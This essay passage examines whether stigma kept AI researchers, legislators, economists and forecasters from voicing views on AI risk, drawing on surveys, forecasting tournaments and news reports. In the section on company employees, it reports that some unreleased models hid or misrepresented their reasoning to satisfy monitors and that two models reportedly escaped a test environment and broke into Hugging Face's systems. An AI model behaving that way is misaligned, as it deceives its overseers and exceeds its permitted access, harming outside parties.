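The best evidence of a gap between what AI researchers say in private and in public comes from surveys that repeated the same question. Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over the same years, researchers' public statements changed enormously. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". By the time of the 2023 survey, many of the best-known people in the field had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

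Between 2022 and 2023, just as prominent researchers were starting to speak out, the average probability that anonymous respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Something other than growing private alarm must therefore have made people more willing to talk, perhaps less fear of embarrassment.

Another explanation is that the danger came to seem closer. The date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. A 5 per cent risk is more urgent if the danger may arrive in the middle of one's career. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority also rose, from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023. Some of those who privately put the risk at 5 per cent in 2016 may have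 kept quiet until then only because nobody had asked them.

### Members of Congress and a book

The evidence about officials is mostly anecdotal. Nate Soares recounts several anecdotes in the MIRI essay that urges people to speak bluntly, all from 2025, when he was seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment. Some praised the book privately, but no member of Congress who did so would endorse it publicly.

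Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would improve itself until it could wipe out humanity, and thought this could start within three years. Soares implies that the other guests shared this fear, in which case everyone at the table had been hiding it.

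These stories fit the argument that people hide what they believe, but they have other explanations. Praising an author to his face is polite and carries no risk, so a member of Congress may have exaggerated in private instead of holding back in public. People have told Soares that officials probably just say what their supporters want to hear. A politician who takes the danger seriously might also reasonably refuse to endorse the book, because an endorsement would tie them to its title and everything its authors propose.

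Soares had more success with national security professionals. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Since he was asking for endorsements, the replies are evidence of what such people will say openly, and they suggest that the subject was less embarrassing in their profession than he had expected. But he didn't pick the seven at random, and even in a random sample of that size, five out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 30 and 96 per cent.

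He openly acknowledges that his evidence is selective. Famous strangers mostly didn't reply, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. People he reached through friends of friends were far more encouraging. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of everyone they approached, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate the overall refusal rate.

### Legislators who had never heard of it

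ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), briefed over 200 parliamentarians in just over a year from December 2024. By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers had agreed to support its campaign publicly, according to Fortune (2026). The supporters named by California Insider include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary.

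Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, said in December 2025 that most lawmakers hadn't heard about superintelligence and its dangers. If he is right, most of them weren't hiding private views on the subject, because they had none. The large number who signed after a briefing also suggests that fear of looking foolish was not a major obstacle, at least in Britain.

The record is selective because ControlAI is reporting on its own success, and it chose whom to approach or met those who were willing. The 200 briefings covered more than one country, so dividing the number of supporters by the number of briefings doesn't give a success rate. Its supporters are also fewer than one in ten members of the British parliament and the devolved assemblies. Both former ministers sit in the House of Lords, so they don't have to face voters, who might find the subject strange.

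American legislators have become more open since Soares wrote. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House subcommittee's discussion that April, which "took a turn toward the existential" as members expressed their anxieties one after another. Like the researchers in the London survey, the legislators also had more ordinary worries than extinction. Those attributed to named members include federal employees putting sensitive data into chatbots and AI systems producing pornographic images of real people.

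In November 2026, after reports that staff at AI companies were alarmed about their own models, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes both by name. They may not be among the people who once praised Soares's book in private. Politicians may also overstate their concern when it is popular, and ControlAI says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages asking representatives to support a ban on developing superintelligence.

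### Employees who doubt that their models are safe

The report that alarmed Schatz and Casar was *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, by the Axios journalist Madison Mills (2026). Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

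The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, or no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

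Interviews with two dozen people can't show what thousands of employees think, and "many" could mean a small minority. The sources included people outside the companies, and those who talk to a reporter are likely to be more worried than those who don't. The interviews are still good evidence that serious private doubts exist, because these people know the models and several of their claims fit public events. For example, OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

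This belief appears to be recent rather than long hidden. The AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that the attitudes of people he knew at the laboratories had begun to change only in June 2026, as models became more persistent and more capable in internal tests. That is one person's impression, but it is what we would expect if people were responding honestly to new evidence.

### Reputation or employer?

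Anonymous sources may be afraid of their colleagues or their employer. A researcher who worries about what others in her field will think of her will have the same worry in her next job. If she instead fears dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of her shares, she may speak freely once she leaves, unless she has signed an agreement that prevents it.

Mills's sources had little reason to worry about looking like cranks. Four months earlier, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories that Fortune (2026) lists include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so an employee of these companies who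 says in general terms that AI may be developing too fast is agreeing with senior leadership.

The leaders' own statements are almost as strong as the anonymous ones. Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment, who wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Employees would speak to her only anonymously about more specific matters, namely how particular unreleased models behave and whether particular executives can be trusted. An employer has obvious reasons to punish people who discuss either.

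Employees have complained about this kind of pressure before. In 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. The passages the newspaper quotes don't mention ridicule. The signatories wanted protection from their employers because, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

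Someone who has just resigned can voice views that an employer's influence had kept private. Marks, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). He added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, and that companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. People who resign over a danger are more worried than those who stay, so his own concern may have affected how he saw his colleagues. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was, but they surveyed the whole field in 2023, and senior staff at a leading company in 2026 had seen much more.

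Besides fear, researchers may stay silent because they think speaking out would change little. Axios describes a consensus that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. A researcher who accepts this may expect that if public criticism slowed her employer, a competitor would take its place.

### How large the gap is, and for whom

Nobody has published signed and anonymous answers to the same question from comparable groups of AI researchers, so the gap between their public and private views has not been measured. For the field as a whole, it was probably real but modest. In 2016, half of the researchers who answered anonymously put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or more, though someone who listened only to public discussion could easily have thought they put it near zero. But most of them had not thought about it much, and it was seldom what worried them most. By 2023, prominent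 researchers' public statements were often more alarming than the typical anonymous answer, so anyone who judged the field by those statements would have overestimated how worried researchers were.

A few legislators were almost certainly more worried in 2025 than they would say in public, but Soares's stories can't show how many. Miotti's account suggests that far more had never encountered the subject. Those legislators need a briefing, and promising to keep the conversation private would make no difference.

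In 2026, the gap between what people say in private and in public looks widest inside the leading AI companies, where it concerns facts more than opinions. Employees say openly that AI may be advancing too fast, but they say only anonymously that they doubt a specific model can be released safely. Outsiders can't check these claims, because the companies control access to the models and decide how much their staff may reveal.

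## Why economists came late to advanced AI

Academic economists were slow to study AI, even though their field routinely studies the effects of new technology and they, unlike staff at AI companies, can publish what they like about it. In June 2026 The Economist complained that most of them seemed "oddly uninterested", in an article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*.

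The magazine counted working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which publishes the main American series of new economics research. Two months into the covid pandemic, close to a third of new NBER papers dealt with it in some way. In 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, papers on covid still outnumbered papers on AI. The share on AI has been rising, but not especially fast.

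The comparison is a little unfair to economists, since Covid shut down whole economies and ChatGPT didn't. Some of the Covid papers of 2024 also probably came from projects started during the pandemic. But the burst of papers in 2020 shows that economists can change subject within weeks, so slow publishing can't explain much of the delay.

### Little to measure

AI has barely shown up in economic statistics, whereas Covid did almost at once. According to The Economist, average unemployment across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, is about the same as when ChatGPT came out. GDP figures contain so little about AI that even investment in its data centres has to be guessed. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects AI to change the world completely within a few years. Yet he told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that in the big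 picture "you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

The few signals that economists have found are hard to interpret. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it had little to do with which firms had adopted AI. The Economist objects that the American decline began when ChatGPT first appeared, and that the chatbot was then nowhere near good enough to replace people. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson's team published a revision based on more data. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, the team found no widespread displacement, but the gap for young workers had widened to 19 per cent.

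The effects of advanced AI did not yet show up in the statistics, which is enough to explain why empirical economists wrote little about it, even without any stigma. But a lack of data excuses only a lack of empirical papers, since theorists can work out what a technology would do before it arrives. AI companies also had some useful data, and one prominent academic told The Economist that he was shocked by how few of his colleagues had even tried to speak to Anthropic or OpenAI.

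### The record of earlier technologies

Economic historians have found that new technology raises incomes, but only slowly. In Britain, decades passed between the inventions of the industrial revolution and faster growth. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, gives more recent examples in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), the Oman Observer's reprint of a New York Times article. Many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them, and companies ignored videoconferencing for years until the pandemic forced them to use it.

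An economist who applied this record to AI would sincerely expect modest effects for years, however clever the machines became, and would have little reason to drop her own research. She would be following much the same rule as Shane Legg's, that most stories of enormous change come to nothing, but with better-documented cases to support it.

The record of earlier technologies is a good guide only if AI resembles them in the ways that matter. One difference is that AI may come to do AI research, while steam engines couldn't design better steam engines. Korinek calculates that fully automating that research could set off explosive growth in as little as three years. Brynjolfsson accepts that technologies sometimes take decades to raise productivity, but doesn't expect AI to take that long.

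### Models in which AI does nothing new

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimated in a paper published in early 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The paper is one of the most influential on the economics of AI, with more than 1,000 citations.

Acemoglu's method, in simplified form, is to multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take over by the average saving on each. If AI takes over 5 per cent of tasks, by value, and makes each 15 per cent cheaper, the total gain is 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 per cent. Spread over ten years, that is close to his result.

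The result of Acemoglu's framework depends heavily on the inputs. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) suggest that each year of progress in AI models cuts the time people need for a professional task by 8 per cent. Putting that figure into the framework, and assuming that AI remains profitable to use, gives productivity growth of about 20 per cent over a decade, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's own estimate.

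Both calculations start from a fixed list of tasks. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues that Acemoglu's estimated gains are small because his model assumes that AI won't do anything new. Someone using the same method on the first railways would have counted the savings on existing journeys and left out the suburbs that grew along the lines.

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes Acemoglu arguing that the pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so his low estimate does not come from reluctance to discuss AI. But a profession's standard models can narrow its research even without stigma. A young economist who wants to estimate the value of products not yet invented has no accepted numbers to use, and a reviewer can easily dismiss the result as speculation.

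### Careers and company jobs

The Economist suggests that economists who don't expect AI to transform the economy may prefer to work on subjects that seem weightier. They would be making that choice out of sincere doubt. Stigma would play a part if economists who did expect a transformation avoided the subject because it would harm their careers, but there is little evidence of that.

Korinek's own career is evidence against this. In 2015 he turned from financial crises to the economics of AI, partly because he had just become a father and could see how fast AI was improving. Before he joined the University of Virginia, he warned his future colleagues that he was changing topics, and by Cole's account they were supportive. But he told this story to his own university's news service, and he already had a record in an established field. Someone just out of graduate school might have received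 less support.

He also provided the best evidence of something like stigma. He told the New York Times that many economists shy away from extreme scenarios, such as AI becoming better than people at every task, and called this "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea". That sounds more like discomfort with the idea than fear of ridicule, but one may lead to the other. When Korinek, Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal edited an NBER volume on the subject, they assured readers in the *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that the possibility was "no longer confined to science fiction", presumably because they expected some readers to think it was.

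More recently, specialists have been leaving universities for AI companies. Korinek has taken leave to work at Anthropic, Ronnie Chatterji of Duke University went to OpenAI, and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago became Google DeepMind's "director of AGI economics". The Economist counts roughly a few dozen such moves. The companies have the best data, and even fairly junior economists there can earn $300,000 a year or more.

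These moves came too late to explain why economists wrote so little about AI in 2023 and 2024, but they may reduce open research from now on. Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago and his colleagues found that AI researchers who move permanently from universities to industry publish fewer papers and file more patents. The moves are also a sign that the subject has prestige, so economists who stay silent about it after this are more likely to be restricted by an employer than afraid of looking like cranks. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in 2025, reportedly frustrated by limits on what he could publish.

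### The same AI, but less growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about what economists believe. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the team paid the experts $100 an hour. The Economist reports the survey under the name of one co-author, Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia.

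Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all of the programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

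An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios described only what AI could do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly people would use it. They gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the American economy both as they actually expected it to develop and as it would develop if the rapid scenario came true. The table gives the median growth forecasts and average probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

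| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Expected annual growth, 2045–2049 | Annual growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The Economist attributes the 5.3 per cent to AI researchers, but about half of the AI experts worked on policy at think tanks and similar organisations, and the rest worked for AI companies.

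Economists and AI experts had almost the same expectations of AI itself, but they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, which is what economists study. If economists had been hiding a belief in powerful AI to avoid embarrassment, they would have been more likely to give it a low probability.

The economists gave detailed reasons for not forecasting explosive growth. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity, that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population would slow growth anyway. Some said that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Perhaps economists also find it embarrassing to forecast explosive growth, though not to discuss advanced AI. But superforecasters, who don't have to impress economists, gave a figure only half a point higher,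 which suggests that embarrassment had little effect on the economists' forecast.

The economists were also unsure of their forecasts. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a one in ten chance that growth would be 7 per cent or more, and a one in ten chance that it would be 1 per cent or less. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for the years to 2030. About 84 per cent came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16 per cent from disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about how far AI would progress.

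Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree more about the AI than about the economics. He may be partly right, because the rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI capability. One respondent may have pictured machines slightly better than people and another machines far beyond them, and the calculation would count the resulting gap between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that this could have happened, but the written answers persuaded them that the effect was small. They also wonder whether the historical figures on the survey screen pulled forecasts towards the past, which would make the forecasts less accurate, though still sincere.

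Sixty-nine people are too few to represent the profession. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, while 24 already worked on AI, so economists as a whole may be less interested in AI than these were. Adjusting the results for experience and continent made little difference.

A cruder check is to compare these answers with ones economists have given under their own names. The University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of leading economists and publishes each member's answer. According to The Economist, only 11 per cent agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next decade. Karger and colleagues, who quote forecasters without naming them, found that the median economist expected American unemployment of 5 per cent in 2030, or 6 per cent if AI progress was rapid. The questions and samples differ, but there is no sign that economists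 express alarm only when nobody can identify them.

### From 2015 to "We Must Act Now"

The timing of economists' changes of mind also suggests that their doubt was sincere. Famous AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton gave public warnings in 2023, which should have made the subject safer for anyone who was holding back. Imas was still somewhat sceptical when ChatGPT came out. He says he changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a problem step by step, and he began to think AI might be "an industrial revolution-scale event, if not more". Other economists changed their minds only in early 2026, after trying AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The timing is weaker evidence, however, if economists take their cues about what is respectable from other economists, few of whom had spoken out by 2023.

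By then a small group had started to organise the field. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) listed nine "Grand Challenges", including growth, the distribution of income, concentrated power and safety risks. The NBER held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford that September and published the papers a year later as *The Economics of Transformative AI* (edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). The book's sixteen studies cover subjects from market structure to human purpose, and the NBER's description mentions possible existential risks.

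On 13 July 2026, between the conference and the book, the same three economists and Cunningham released a statement, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed. They came from the political left and right and included technology executives as well as economists.

The statement's signers agree that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention job losses and higher living standards as possible results. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of AI now, and to build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

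That commits nobody to a forecast. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, the average in Karger's survey, can consistently sign, because "may" and "could" are compatible with a 14 per cent chance. The text contains no probabilities or growth figures and proposes no specific policy. IBTimes UK's *AI May Give Us Only a Few Years* notes that signers don't ask anyone to slow AI development. They don't mention human extinction either. Axios thinks the organisers got such broad agreement by keeping the wording "tight and vague". The signatures show that by July 2026 a leading economist could publicly compare AI with the Industrial Revolution at little risk, but not how many signers expected anything on that scale.

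The call to steer AI is the statement's most specific and most controversial part. Acemoglu has said he couldn't sign the first version and helped revise it. Noah Smith, an economics writer, guesses in Noahpinion's *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)* that Acemoglu contributed the call to steer AI. Smith refused to sign partly because he feared people would later associate him with whatever policies the organisers chose. This is a reputational reason for staying silent, but a different one from the fear of looking like a crank.

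### The case for caution

Smith also argues that economists have been right so far. In July 2026, Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about as likely to have a job as before ChatGPT. Technologists' predictions had been less accurate. Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within a few years, but hospitals then hired more of them at higher pay. On the weekend before the statement came out, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*.

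Cautious economists also worry about what governments would do with a warning. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He is glad nobody steered the steam engine, and thinks the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. Smith adds that inventors can't know whether a general-purpose technology will replace workers or make them more useful. James Watt couldn't have listed the uses of steam power in 1765, and a panel of experts would also be guessing about the uses of AI.

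Korinek answers that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The employment figures can't settle this, because they reflect the AI that companies already use and are little guide to the effects of a system that could do most jobs.

Cochrane's and Smith's arguments are strong against large interventions in a technology that nobody understands yet. They are much weaker against research, which costs little and is how economists would find out which policies to avoid. If AI progress is rapid, the surveyed economists expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. A one in seven chance of that would justify a good deal more research.

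These economists are cautious about growth but still support some preparation. Seventy-two per cent favoured paying to retrain workers who lose their jobs to automation, and 62 per cent favoured more generous unemployment insurance for them. Only 14 per cent supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57 per cent of the public. But the economists gave even retraining only about a 10 per cent chance of being adopted by the end of 2026, because they expected politicians to do little until AI had caused more disruption.

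## How far forecasters underestimated AI, and whether stigma explains it

Nobody can check the economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s yet, but many forecasts about AI itself can now be compared with what happened. They are a good test of the stigma explanation because some of the forecasters earned money for accuracy, an incentive that Stephen Morris left out of his model of the adviser who loses credibility by saying "real". If people underestimate a technology because they fear looking foolish, forecasters who are paid for accuracy and whom few outsiders can identify should underestimate it less.

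### A tournament with prizes

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Roughly half were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. The rest were superforecasters, who had proved their accuracy mostly on political and economic questions up to two years ahead. Everyone first forecast alone, then in a team from their own group, then in a mixed team, and once more after seeing other teams' forecasts.

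The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week for three or four months and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, explained that they set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and judged short-range forecasts by a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe.

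Under one common rule of this kind, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event has a 20 per cent chance can expect a penalty of 0.16 if she says so, and 0.18 if she says 5 per cent to avoid seeming gullible. The difference is small, so a forecaster with a lot to lose from ridicule might still give the lower number.

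Participants in the tournament risked little damage to their reputations. The organisers mostly reported the medians of whole groups, and one participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, remembers teammates as a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames".

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score forecasts of human extinction, so they asked for each person's own view without a reward, and then rewarded people for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger's team had found in an experiment with 1,500 members of the public that this method improved accuracy about as much as rewarding accuracy directly. But it can't reveal stigma, because if everyone is too embarrassed to give a high number, the bonus goes to whoever predicts the low one. The short-range questions don't have this problem, because those forecasts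 can be scored against what happened.

### What they expected

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 questions, and it scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI went on to achieve. The figures come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

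| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (problems from high-school competitions) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

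The same advances in language models lay behind all four events, so it is fairer to say that the forecasters had one big surprise than four. If the events had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Stigma would produce this pattern, since green hydrogen was a respectable subject and powerful AI was not, but so would misjudging how much faster software improves than industrial equipment.

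Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that continued the existing trend. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to people's views of long-term risk. The experts' better record on AI is therefore little reason to prefer their estimate of a 3 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 over the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 per cent.

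Forecasters had also underestimated AI before the tournament. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI benchmark scores for June 2022. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, describes the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The superforecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise from about 7 per cent to 13 and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but it reached 50. Steinhardt had expected less progress than the superforecasters, and he had the impression that most of his colleagues expected even less.

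### Later forecasts, and a better year

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after it became a respectable subject. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

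Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they were at $100 billion in July. Todd had been more bullish than most people but still underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

Forecasters look better in a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It covers predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about the end of that year.

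| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

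The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report that their models were good at hacking. Epoch AI also judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but that was before a correction raised the result from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent. The forecast was nearly 13 points below the corrected result.

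Forecasting three years ahead is harder than forecasting one, because errors in a growth rate compound. If something doubles every year but is expected to grow by half, the forecast will be 25 per cent too low after one year, 58 per cent after three and 94 per cent after ten. The superforecasters' reputation also rests on short horizons, so their record was a much weaker guide to a technical question three years ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away.

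But the superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest looked only about one year ahead and still missed badly. The later survey drew a very different group of 421 people, mostly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a publication about AI. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They had also just seen several years of surprises, including a new OpenAI model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent around the time of the survey.

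The volunteers' enthusiasm alone doesn't explain their accuracy, because those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. Following the field closely may have helped more than enthusiasm, though the survey offers no way to separate that from the advantage of forecasting in 2025 instead of 2021.

Some enthusiasts have expected too much of AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that several influential forecasts greatly overestimated the length of research tasks AI can complete on its own. Todd's title therefore fits test scores and revenue better than messy everyday work.

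### Surprised without being embarrassed

Fear of looking foolish can't be the whole explanation for how far people underestimated AI. The tournament's superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance, even though they could earn money by being right, mostly went by usernames, and were generalists with no standing in AI research to protect. They also had no reason to be embarrassed by the questions about test scores, since nobody looks like a crank for predicting that a computer will do well at school mathematics.

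Comparing the AI experts with the superforecasters suggests that stigma doesn't explain the low forecasts. If forecasters had kept their numbers low to avoid AI researchers' scorn, the AI experts should have given the lowest numbers, because those researchers were their colleagues. Instead, they gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four results. The comparison is limited, though, because the experts who stayed in the tournament may have been unusually comfortable with strange ideas. According to comments under the institute's announcement, about 42 per cent of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out.

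The 421 volunteers' median revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, and embarrassment is even less likely to explain their error. Three-quarters of them put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10 per cent. People willing to say that are unlikely to lower a revenue forecast out of embarrassment. Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19 billion.

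Fear of embarrassment may improve forecasts when the answer will arrive soon. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the answer. If so, the fear of being proved wrong is useful, unlike the fear of being laughed at by colleagues.

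### Whether stigma acted earlier

A defender of the stigma explanation can accept all this and reply that stigma had its effect before the forecasts were made. If the subject's reputation had kept able people from studying how fast AI was improving, forecasters in 2022 would have had little to read except news stories and warnings about hype.

Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, gives some support to this reply. In an account that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he says that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected the latest progress in AI was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, lists similar arguments from the teams' written explanations, including the failed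 predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Superforecasters gave only a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI existed.

But someone who discounts a claim because similar claims have failed is relying on a track record, and may feel no embarrassment. Another participant had the opposite complaint to McCluskey's, writing in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their views.

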